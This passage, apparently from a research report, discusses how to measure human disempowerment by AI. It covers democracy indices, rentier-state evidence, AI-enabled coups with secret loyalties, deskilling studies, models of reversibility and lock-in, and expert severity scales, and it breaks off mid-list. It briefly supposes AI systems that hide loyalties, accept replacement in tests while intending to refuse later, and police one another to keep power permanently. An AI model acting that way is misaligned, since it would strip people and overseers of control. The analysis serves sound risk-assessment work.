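Other V-Dem indicators track what happens in practice more closely. Experts judge whether the legislature actually investigates the executive, how widely leaders consult before important decisions, and whether they give reasons for their positions. A parliament in case A might score well on all of these, because it could hold hearings, consult hundreds of organisations and publish long justifications while AI systems chose the policy and wrote the reasons.

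The majoritarian principle of democracy, under which most people must be able to carry out their will in policy, best fits the problem, but V-Dem has not managed to measure it fully. Coppedge and colleagues identify seven principles of democracy and publish full indices for only five. For the majoritarian principle, they offer an index of whether different parties control different parts of government, which would not show whether any party's decisions mattered.

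Lazar and Cuéllar make a related objection to judging AI's political effects by institutions alone. They argue that the values institutions exist to serve are what matter, including the relationship between citizens and civic decisions. On the strictest institutional view, by contrast, AI harms democracy only if it helps turn democracies into non-democracies. Focusing on election results can also mislead, because so many factors shape them and an advantage one side gains from a new technology tends to spread to the other by the next election.

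### Whether policy follows what people want

Studies of policy responsiveness compare what citizens want with what governments do. In the best-known American study, published in 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

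Gilens and Page found that a policy change was adopted about 18% of the time when 20% of the affluent supported it, and about 45% of the time when 80% did. After they accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, support among average citizens made almost no difference.

Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical model was likely to underestimate average citizens' influence by a wide margin. In 2017, J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the rich got the outcome they wanted 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. This small gap suggests that average citizens do not usually lose, but it does not show that they caused the outcomes they liked, because another group might have wanted the same thing.

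The same difficulty would be more severe with AI systems. Suppose that in case A the systems' plans happen to match public opinion on 85 of 100 questions, and the systems go ahead with the other 15 anyway. Policy agrees with the public 85% of the time, even though the public has no influence. Suppose that in case D the plans also match on 85 questions, but people reverse 90% of the rest, so policy agrees with the public about 98% of the time. The two overall figures look fairly similar, even though people win 90% of the disagreements in case D and none in case A.

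A government could record what its AI systems propose before anyone objects, then measure the fraction of disagreements, weighted by stakes, that end the way the public wanted. This indicator would fail if the systems changed people's minds, because few disagreements would be left. It would also miss the influence people have when the systems withhold proposals because they predict that people would reject them.

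### States that need their people

A second group of indicators would measure how much a state would lose if people stopped cooperating. Kulveit and colleagues' premise that states serve people partly because they need them suggests these indicators. They argue that the need for an educated workforce and a motivated army encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights, and that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services.

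The first candidate measure is the share of public revenue that comes from human labour. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of federal revenue, although some of this is tax on dividends and capital gains. If AI systems did most of the work, more of the revenue would have to come from taxes on AI companies' profits. Those companies might then gain the leverage over government that ordinary taxpayers had lost.

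Tax statistics could hide this change. Suppose a government pays out $1,000 billion a year in basic income and collects $200 billion of it back through a sales tax. Its accounts would show $200 billion in tax from households, but it would save money by ending both the payments and the tax. An analyst should subtract what the state pays people from what it collects from them. Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution may reverse the old relationship, giving the state economic leverage over its citizens.

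Net contributions are an imperfect guide to influence. Pensioners in many democracies receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians work hard to win their votes. However, pensioners may benefit from living in states that depend on other people's work. Nobody has seen how an electorate made up almost entirely of net recipients would fare.

Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and governments have to avoid antagonising the communities they recruit from. In Sri Lanka, mass protests and resignations across the government preceded President Gotabaya Rajapaksa's departure in 2022, and Nord and colleagues report that the country has since reached its highest ever democracy score. Resignations threaten a leader less if software can replace everyone who resigns. A useful indicator would therefore be how many people have to act before the state can use force. The number of people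 it employs could be misleading, because an army might keep 100,000 soldiers on its payroll after its drones could operate without any of them.

Civil servants have a less visible kind of power because they decide how to apply general rules to particular people. An analyst could count the decisions in which officials may override an AI system's recommendation and their override takes effect. But more discretion does not always give the public more influence, because a corrupt official can use it to ignore a law that voters wanted. Automation might reduce that kind of abuse.

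### Evidence from states that live on oil

Kulveit compared AI-run states with oil states, which are rentier states because they get much of their income from outside sources. He and his colleagues argue that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its wealth to buy the loyalty of the military and social elites.

In an influential 2001 statistical study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, Michael Ross found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences. He also found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduced demands for a say in government, oil money paid for repression, and wealth from oil did not bring the social changes that usually accompany growth.

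Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed individual countries over much longer periods instead of comparing countries with and without oil, which differ in many ways that statistics cannot fully capture. They found that growing reliance on natural resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and in many of their analyses it went with more democracy. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil revenue that foreign companies had kept. An average over two centuries could hide such a change.

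Saudi Arabia currently scores among the lowest countries on the Liberal Democracy Index, and Norway is among the top three. More than one explanation fits these scores. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, so when a country finds oil may matter as much as how much revenue it earns from it.

The analogy between oil wealth and AI is plausible but uncertain. Oil money can replace taxes, but governments that rely on it still need people to police protests and process benefit claims. AI systems might eventually replace taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once, in which case the history of rentier states could understate the danger. On the other hand, established democracies would enter this period with courts, parties and voters who expect to be heard. A fall in revenue from labour would be a reason to check the other indicators, but would not by itself show that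 people had lost influence.

### Laws, courts and culture

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several further political and cultural indicators, which differ in how closely they track control.

One proposed proxy for whether people can understand legislation is its complexity. Length and the number of cross-references are easy to count, but tax codes were long and confusing well before AI, and people could still change them. A very simple law can also take power away from people. "The ministry shall follow the model's recommendations" is one short sentence, but it would hand the ministry's decisions to the model. A better test would be to give citizens and legislators realistic cases and ask them to predict, without AI help, how the law would apply to each one.

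The role of AI in courts and security services is closer to the use of power, but a count of AI tools would treat a court that uses AI to transcribe hearings the same as one that uses it to set sentences. It matters more whether a defendant can reach a human judge who has the time and authority to overturn the result. For security services, the equivalent is the share of arrests, searches and attacks that would go ahead even if every person involved objected.

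The proposed cultural indicator is the share of widely consumed content made primarily by AI. The word "widely" is essential because AI's share of titles can differ greatly from its share of views. If AI makes a million videos that get ten views each, and a human-made film gets 90 million views, AI accounts for almost all the titles but only 10% of the views. An analyst would also have to decide how to classify a song with human lyrics and an AI voice.

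Even a careful measure of authorship could fail to show who controls culture. An AI system that chose every item in people's news feeds could have enormous influence while showing them only human work, and a director who used AI to make every frame of a film might have more control over it than directors have ever had. Audiences also matter, because human creators may start catering to AI systems that summarise, recommend or consume their work.

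Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how AI changes the spread of culture. Their example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing Chat displayed in early 2023. Users' posts and news stories about it became part of the data for later models, and a few lines of instructions could then produce similar behaviour in a model from another company. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily. Researchers could look for other ideas that spread this way, though it is hard to say how many would amount to a loss of human influence.

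Relationships with AI companions are the weakest of these proxies, because a person who talks to a chatbot every evening may have lost no political influence. This proxy would be stronger if many people took their political views from companions that one company controlled.

### How a few people could take power

Disempowerment could also happen if a small group used AI to seize the state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, warns in its summary that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to stage such a coup, and that it could happen even in established democracies.

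*AI-enabled coups* identifies three risk factors. AI workers could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. All three matter because, as the paper's forum version notes, even dictators today depend on others to staff their armies and civil service.

The most direct indicator is the number of people whose cooperation a plotter or ruler needs. This is close to the size of a minimal decisive coalition, but it also counts the people who carry out decisions. Suppose a coup requires 2,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing or raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does is about two in a billion. If AI reduces the number to 20, the chance rises to 82%. Real plotters choose people they trust, and one refusal can encourage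 others, so the figures only illustrate how quickly protection against a coup can disappear as fewer people are needed.

It would be difficult to estimate how many people a plotter would have to win over to seize power from a real government. 80,000 Hours' notes for a podcast with Davidson mention a guess that 10,000 obedient military drones might be enough. The plotter would have to win over 10,000 people if each drone needed its own pilot, but only ten if one person could direct 1,000 drones. Armed forces could report how many drones one person can direct without revealing how the drones work.

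Exclusive access has at least two dimensions: how many people can use the most capable systems without restrictions, and how long it takes anyone else to get something comparable. If thirty people have such access, a three-year lead is more worrying than a two-month one. The indicator can also rise because of a safety measure, since a company may restrict access to keep a model's hacking abilities away from criminals.

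Wider access to AI capabilities can reduce one group's advantage while increasing the number of groups that could try to disrupt a government, so an analyst needs to track both effects. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an online post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, argues that such capabilities will reach competitors and eventually open models. Fewer people would then be needed to disrupt a government at a critical moment.

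Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their systems with several stakeholders and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The number of providers is easy to count, but it can overstate their independence, because five contractors might all resell the same model. Oversight has the same problem. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *AI-enabled coups* worried that leaders might respond to the risk by installing their own allies to supervise AI companies. In that case, adding more supervisors would provide little extra protection, because they would all owe their jobs to the same leader.

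Secret loyalties are the hardest factor to measure, because a system could appear to serve thousands of officials while secretly serving one person. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits to look for them. Auditors could test themselves on models in which their own coworkers had planted loyalties. Finding these would be reassuring only about similar loyalties, as with errors planted to test human overseers, and a real plotter would have more reason to hide a loyalty well.

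### Should rule by operators and rule by AI get the same grade?

It makes little difference to people outside the ruling group whether operators or AI systems rule. Counting the twelve operators in case B as having influence would lower the share of humanity without influence only from 100% to 99.99999985%.

Whether rule by operators is less severe than rule by an AI system depends on the particular operators and systems, so the grade should not rest only on whether the rulers are human. Under operators, human aims would still shape the future. Twelve people might care about their families, their countries or human culture, while an AI system might care about none of these. But human rulers can also want revenge, worship or obedience, which an indifferent AI system would not.

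Another argument is that human rulers may be easier to remove because they age and quarrel. Nord and colleagues found that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise become democracies. That figure excludes autocracies that never begin, and the successes took place in states that still needed soldiers, officials and voters, so it would be a mistake to apply it to rulers who needed none of them. Any remaining advantage would belong in a measure of how easily people could regain influence, not of how much they have lost.

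The distinction can also be hard to apply. Operators who rely on AI systems for all their information might give orders every day yet control very little. A system that seemed to govern alone might secretly serve one person. An analyst would sometimes know that the public had lost its influence without knowing who had gained it.

It therefore seems reasonable to give the two outcomes the same grade for lost influence, and to record separately who rules, what they want and how they might lose power.

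### Political scores for the test cases

The table assumes that elections and civil liberties survive in cases A, B and D, and that people in case D win 90% of disagreements, as before.

| Case | Liberal Democracy Index | Disagreements that people win | People the rulers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Could stay near 0.8 | None | None |
| B | Could stay near 0.8 | None, outside the twelve | Twelve at most |
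| C | Today's level | As today on Earth, none elsewhere | As today on Earth, none elsewhere |
| D | Could stay near 0.8 | 90% | Possibly few |
| E | Falls, then recovers | Fall, then recover | Many |

The index gives its worst score to case E, in which institutions break down for a time, and may not distinguish case A from case D. Another V-Dem indicator, which measures how evenly political power is distributed by socioeconomic position, might detect case B, because experts who knew about the twelve operators would presumably give that case a very low score. They would have no such reason to lower the score in case A, where rich and poor are equally powerless.

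Counting the people that rulers need has the opposite weakness, because it could raise a false alarm. AI systems do most of the state's work in case D, so the count could be almost as low as in case A, even though people in case D keep their influence because the systems comply when they object. Refusing to work might stop nothing, however, so people would have little to bargain with if the systems stopped complying.

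## Reversibility and the problem of showing that a loss is permanent

If the AI systems in case D stopped complying, people there would lose their influence, as people in case A have. Whether the loss was permanent would depend on their chances of regaining that influence, and their share of decisions or income at the time would not measure those chances.

Reversibility is the probability that people will regain meaningful influence (restoration) within a stated time and with a stated level of sacrifice. A population might have a 20% chance of regaining control within 50 years by peaceful means, but a 60% chance if it were willing to shut down the systems that grow its food and live through years of shortage. A single probability with no stated time or level of sacrifice would hide this difference.

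### A model of restoration

The simplest model assumes that people have the same small chance *r* of regaining influence every year, however long they have been without it. The probability that the loss persists after *T* years is then

P(*T*) = exp(−*rT*)

and reversibility over the same period is 1 − exp(−*rT*).

| Yearly chance of restoration | Loss persists after 20 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
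|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 0.7% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An analyst could hardly distinguish the last two rows after a century of observation. Suppose the analyst initially considers permanence and a 0.1% yearly chance of restoration equally likely. After 100 years without restoration, the analyst should raise the probability of permanence from 50% to only 52.5%. Ruling out a 0.1% yearly chance with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without restoration.

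A long record of disempowerment can wrongly suggest that the loss is permanent. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of Poland in 1795, and a hundred years later there was still no independent Polish state. Poland regained its independence in 1918, after the empires that ruled it had collapsed.

If *r* is constant and above zero, people are certain to regain influence eventually. Strict permanence would require *r* to be exactly zero, which no record can establish. A practical definition therefore needs a cut-off, as does any severity grade based on how long a loss lasts. One definition collected in the online post *What is lock-in?* treats a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. If "very probably" means 90% and "a very long time" means 1,000 years, *r* has to be below about 0.01%.

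The yearly chance of people regaining influence could also change. Suppose it starts at 2% and halves every 20 years, as people who remember how to govern themselves die and the new arrangement becomes harder to remove. The yearly chance never reaches zero, but the probability that people never regain influence is still 56%. A loss can therefore be permanent even if it could have been reversed at any time.

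So an analyst cannot read permanence off a record, and has to infer it from whatever keeps *r* low.

### What could keep people from regaining influence

In his RAND interview, Boudreaux gave three reasons why disempowerment could be hard to reverse. AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back, and might not. People might no longer have the skills to take over, even if they had an opportunity. AI systems embedded in many decision-making structures would be costly and complex to remove. A fourth reason is that rulers with an obedient army could stop people from trying to regain power.

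The effects of these obstacles multiply. If an opening arises in 5% of years and people have a 20% chance of using it successfully, *r* is 1%. If lost skills cut their chance of success to 2%, *r* falls to 0.1%, even though the rulers are no more determined than before. Each obstacle therefore needs its own indicator.

The best evidence of rulers' willingness to hand power back is how they respond when someone reduces their authority in a way that materially harms their interests. An operator's compliance with a court order to give up a profitable system is stronger evidence than a promise to comply. Such evidence is weaker for AI systems, because a system that intended to keep power might accept replacement in every test and refuse only when refusal would succeed.

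Skills are easier to count. Suppose a country would need 5,000 people to run its electricity grid without AI, has 1,000 who could do it, and can train 500 a year. Rebuilding the workforce would take eight years, or longer if the trainers retire first. This recovery time is more informative than the number of experts, because a country with few experts but good technical schools may recover faster than one with many experts close to retirement.

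The cost of removing a system depends on how much else relies on it. Replacing one system might cost $10 million, but if 40 others use its output and each costs $5 million to adapt, the total is $210 million. An organisation could estimate this cost every year as a fraction of its budget. It should not rely on the supplier's estimate, since the supplier has a reason to make leaving look expensive.

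To assess control of force, an analyst could estimate what fraction of weapons, data centres and power supplies people could disconnect by hand without an AI system's cooperation. The ability to disconnect them would be of little use, however, if hospitals and water pumps stopped along with the system and nobody could run them.

### Evidence of lost skills

The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for growths such as adenomas, which can become cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviewed a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect growths. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at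 least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Lost skill could explain the drop, but the study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. The average number of adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could affect how many growths they found. A larger share of the later patients were men, but this difference alone should have raised the detection rate, because doctors find adenomas more often in men. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, noted that the study covered only one AI system and that the endoscopy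 department underwent major changes partway through.

A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the percentage of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

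| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. The trial does not refute the Polish study, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI also did not improve experienced doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal.

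Experiments outside medicine have tested what happens immediately after people lose access to AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Those who had used AI and then lost it performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never used it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes similar results in school mathematics and programming but cautions that they do not establish durable skill loss. In the school mathematics study, a tutor program designed to support learning avoided most of the harm, so the effect may depend on how people use AI.

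*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes people working with AI as often more capable than before. It describes the evidence that they become less capable without it as small, contested and at odds with much of the research on earlier technologies. That seems a fair reading. Even a confirmed drop in individual performance would be far from showing that the loss is permanent, because people can practise again.

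A society would find it harder to recover a skill that nobody had learned in the first place. In a model described by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, people who get good answers from AI make less effort to learn, but their learning also maintains shared knowledge, which must stay above a critical threshold to sustain itself. In the model, modestly accurate AI can leave society better off, while very accurate AI does more harm than good. This is a theoretical result, and nobody has shown that any real profession is close to such a threshold.

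### Testing whether people could take over

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations benchmark their "reversibility capacity" by assessing whether they could restore human decision-making if the loss of agency accelerated. They say this would require maintaining human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means to deliberate.

The most direct test is to operate a service without its AI. This test could use the design of the Norwegian trial, which measured performance before, during and after the use of AI. Suppose a benefits office processed 7,000 claims a week before it had AI and 10,000 with it. Managers turn the AI off, and the office processes 3,500 claims in the first week and, after two months, 6,300 a week. Staff have recovered 90% of the office's old capacity, but only 63% of what the public now expects, so the backlog grows by 3,700 claims a week. The 63% figure is a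 better indicator of whether the office could stay without AI for long.

Where mistakes could kill people, staff could instead work through copies of real cases while the AI keeps running the live service. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration was concerned about pilots' reliance on automation, so it encouraged airlines to keep pilots' skills in use by having them fly manually when conditions allowed.

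A useful test would also cover the decision to stop using a system. Testers could check who is allowed to give the order, whether it takes effect, and whether the supplier can delay it. They could also ask a second supplier to take over within 30 days, to see whether the organisation depends on one company or on AI in general.

One office's success could be misleading if it borrowed staff from other offices that still had AI. Several connected services would have to take part at once to expose this. A drill can show whether people have the skills to take over and what doing so would cost. But because it takes place with the permission of whoever is in charge, it cannot show whether rulers would allow a real takeover that they opposed.

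### How autocracies and foreign rule have ended

Counting how often rulers fall can greatly overstate how often people regain influence, because coups often replace one autocrat with another. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The public therefore played a direct part in only about a fifth of these cases.

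The table lists several ways autocratic or foreign rule has ended, with an example of each and how AI might block that route.

| What ended the rule | Example | How AI might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's death | Spain after Franco died in 1975 | AI systems need not age, and could keep following a dead ruler's instructions |
| A revolt by insiders | Portuguese officers' coup in 1974, which also led to independence for Portugal's African colonies | Rulers need fewer officers and officials |
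| Mass protest that soldiers joined or would not suppress | The Philippines in 1986 | Machines do not refuse orders out of sympathy |
| Defeat from outside | Nazi Germany in 1945 | A worldwide regime has no outside enemy |
| The cost of holding on | French rule in Algeria, which ended in 1962 after a long war | Automated control could be much cheaper |

AI might not remove all of these causes. The twelve operators in case B could still quarrel, and each might have AI systems to use against the others. Rival states with comparable AI could keep one another from ruling the world. AI could also create new chances to reverse the loss, for example if a technical fault disabled the rulers' systems or people used AI to organise resistance secretly.

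This history is also a biased sample for estimating *r*, because people tend to remember the nations that recovered. Many conquered peoples never regained control of their lands, and an estimate should include them.

### Could AI make lock-in last?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make it feasible for an arrangement to last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper does not claim that this is likely.

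The argument starts with the claim that digital systems can preserve aims without the changes that come with death and succession. Later judges have to guess what a constitution's drafters meant, but AI systems could store a detailed record of the original values, perhaps including a digital copy of a person's mind, and consult it whenever a new question came up.

Error correction can keep the record intact. Suppose a system stores three copies of every piece of data and regularly restores any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has a one in a million chance of corruption between checks, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance that a majority are corrupted is about one in 100 million billion.

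The last step is enforcement, which could fall to an institution run by many AI systems with the same aims. They could check one another for changes in those aims and replace any system that had changed. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, no internal rebellion or rival could overthrow it, and spreading it across many locations would protect it from natural disasters.

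In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his case that this century could shape the very long-run future. He described his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it, only informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* supplied much of the missing detail, but several objections remain.

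- Copying protects against random corruption, not against a mistake in the original. If every copy has the same flaw, they will all agree with one another.
- Stored values may not settle questions that their authors never imagined. Consulting a copy of someone's mind would produce an answer, but possibly not the one that the person would have reached after living through the intervening centuries.
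- The argument requires AI systems that reliably pursue a chosen aim, and nobody has shown how to guarantee this over such periods.
- One institution has to become dominant. If several powers keep competing, each may have to change in order to survive.

The objections are more about whether particular values would last than about whether people would regain influence. Riedel's definition of lock-in, quoted in *What is lock-in?*, requires a single highest decision-maker with stable values, but people could be permanently disempowered without either. AI rulers could change their aims every decade, or fight each other for centuries, without any faction giving people a say. Evidence that AI systems drift therefore raises *r* only if the drift creates openings that people can use.

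### The point of no return

People may lose the chance to prevent disempowerment well before any measure of influence falls. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that the date that matters is when people who want to reduce AI risk can no longer do much about it. He calls this the point of no return and describes three ways in which it could come before AI systems visibly hold power:

- A superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and others will soon build and release their own.
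- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing development or keeping AI out of positions of power.
- AI tools for persuasion have damaged public debate so badly that governments and AI projects will not take the risk seriously.

In each case, elections, incomes and the share of decisions that people make could look much as they did before. Kokotajlo also acknowledges that influence might disappear gradually over several years, with no single date of loss.

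Preparation time is one reason the point of no return comes before the visible loss. Suppose people could still replace a country's AI systems until 2045 but would need eight years of training to do it. They would have to start by 2037. Starting in 2038 would be too late, even though nothing visible would have changed in the meantime.

The date also depends on who is acting and what they can do. A government might still be able to close data centres long after an individual campaigner had lost any chance of influencing policy. *AI timelines and points of no return*, an online discussion, includes a "soft" point of no return, in which AI systems could technically be turned off but there is too little geopolitical will to do it. One commenter objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence today does not make a loss irreversible. In the model, a lack of will may lower *r* for a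 time without bringing it to zero.

### Putting a price on irreversibility

Economists place a value on being able to change course later, which they call option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits are uncertain. Development is irreversible, but a preserved area can still be developed later. They showed that people who will learn more later should count the loss of the option to preserve as a cost of developing now, even if they are indifferent to risk.

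The same reasoning applies to handing over control. Suppose a society would gain 10 units of benefit in the first decade after letting AI systems run its government. By the end of that decade, it will know whether the systems serve people well, even if it has not handed over control. There is a 60% chance that they serve people well, which would add another 50 units, and a 40% chance that they serve people badly, which would subtract 50.

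| Choice | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Hand over control irreversibly now | 10 + 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 20 |
| Wait ten years, then hand over only if the systems serve people well | 0.6 × 50 = 30 |
| Hand over now with a way back that always works | 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 40 |

Handing over control irreversibly has a positive expected benefit, but waiting is better. A reliable way to take control back is worth 20 units, the difference between the first and last rows. If it works only with probability *R*, it is worth 20*R*, so handing over now is better than waiting only if *R* is above 50%. A society could use this kind of calculation to decide how much to spend on training people and testing replacements.

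The result depends on the assumed numbers. If the first decade's benefit were 25 units, perhaps because AI systems would cure serious diseases sooner, even an irreversible handover would be better than waiting. The ability to reverse the handover is worthless if people cannot tell when the systems are serving them badly, or if the systems have persuaded them to approve of whatever happens. The calculation also needs a common unit for gains in welfare and losses of control.

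### Reversibility in the test cases

The table follows the original descriptions of the cases, so the probabilities of 0% and 100% are assumptions.

| Case | Restoration within 20 years | Restoration within 100 years | What an analyst would have to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | That AI systems will never return control and people cannot take it |
| B, everyone but the twelve | 0% | 0% | That control will not return to the public when the operators die or quarrel |
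| C | Nothing lost on Earth, 0% elsewhere | Nothing lost on Earth, 0% elsewhere | That people can never gain a say over the other 99% of resources |
| D | Nothing to restore | Nothing to restore | That people could still take over if the systems stopped complying |
| E | 100% | 100% | That institutions give people real influence again |

An analyst living in case A would not know that the true probability of restoration was zero. After a century without restoration, the analyst could rule out only yearly probabilities above about 3% from the record alone. Any stronger conclusion would require evidence about the AI systems' aims, people's remaining skills, how hard the systems would be to remove, and who controls the use of force.

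In case B, all twelve operators would probably die within the first century, unless AI had greatly extended their lives. If their chosen successors took over smoothly, that would be stronger evidence of permanence than the same number of years under the original twelve, because the arrangement would have survived one of the main causes that ended earlier autocracies.

In case D, an analyst should also assess whether people could run essential services themselves if the systems refused to comply. Two societies with the same 90% success rate in disagreements could face very different risks, depending on the answer.

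The 100% in case E refers only to influence, since no recovery of institutions would bring back the 80 million dead.

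## Severity grades, forecasting questions and combined scores

Decisions, income, political power and reversibility each have a separate figure, and in case D the figures conflict. To compare case D with a war or a pandemic, an analyst needs to turn these figures into one grade. Researchers have mostly tried written severity scales and questions for forecasters. An analyst could also combine the figures with a formula.

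### A scale with five levels

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that each risk might cause by 2030.

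The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of them are shown here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
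| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in" |

The other seven kinds of harm are infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, rights violations and privacy violations. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, told experts to use the highest level that any of those harms reached.

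Three of the 24 risks in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* are close to permanent disempowerment. The first is power centralization, defined as AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own powerful AI systems. This resembles case B. The second is misalignment, in which AI systems act against human goals and may seek power. The third is loss of human agency, in which people delegate key decisions to AI systems, or the systems make decisions that reduce human control.

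Experts gave power centralization an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody adopted new measures against AI risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 25%. If governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, the chance fell to 11%. For misalignment, it fell from about 17% to 9%. Loss of human agency was not among the five most severe risks. With mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5% and only five others stayed above 10%, so its chance of causing catastrophe was between 5% and 10%.

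These figures don't show how likely people are to lose control. Under the highest-level rule, power centralization could count as catastrophic because it cost $100 billion, even if every democracy survived. Two experts who both answered 18% might have imagined different events. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

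The survey also suits sudden disasters better than slow ones. A loss of influence that took thirty years would barely have begun by 2030, and Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may picture security disasters more easily than gradual social change.

No column covers power held by AI systems themselves. Most columns would put case A at level 1, because people there are safe, rich and free to speak. In the democratic norms column, an expert who checked whether elections took place would also choose level 1, but one who asked whether the elections decided anything might choose level 5, for global democratic collapse. The overall grade for case A therefore depends on how the expert interprets that cell. The top level is also open-ended, so the 80 million deaths in case E get the same grade as human extinction.

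MIT FutureTech's interactive chart, *Severity × Likelihood*, gives each risk an expected severity, which is the average of the five severity levels weighted by their probabilities. Probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5 give an expected severity of 2.55. This average can mislead because the levels form an ordinal scale. A risk that is certain to reach level 3 has the same expected severity as one with an even chance of level 1 or level 5. In terms of physical harm, the first risk would cause at most 99 casualties, while the second would cause at least 500,000 deaths on average.

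Risks with similar average scores can also differ in their estimated chance of catastrophe. False information scored 3.44 and power centralization 3.47, but experts gave the first a 12.8% chance of catastrophe and the second 18.0%. The confidence intervals for those two percentages overlap, so the difference may not be real.

### Deviation, Bounded and Strict loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote a scale specifically for loss of control in their Loss of Control Playbook. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Twelve of these were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They then described three grades:

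- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. It costs less than about $1.4 billion, a limit they took from a US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation.
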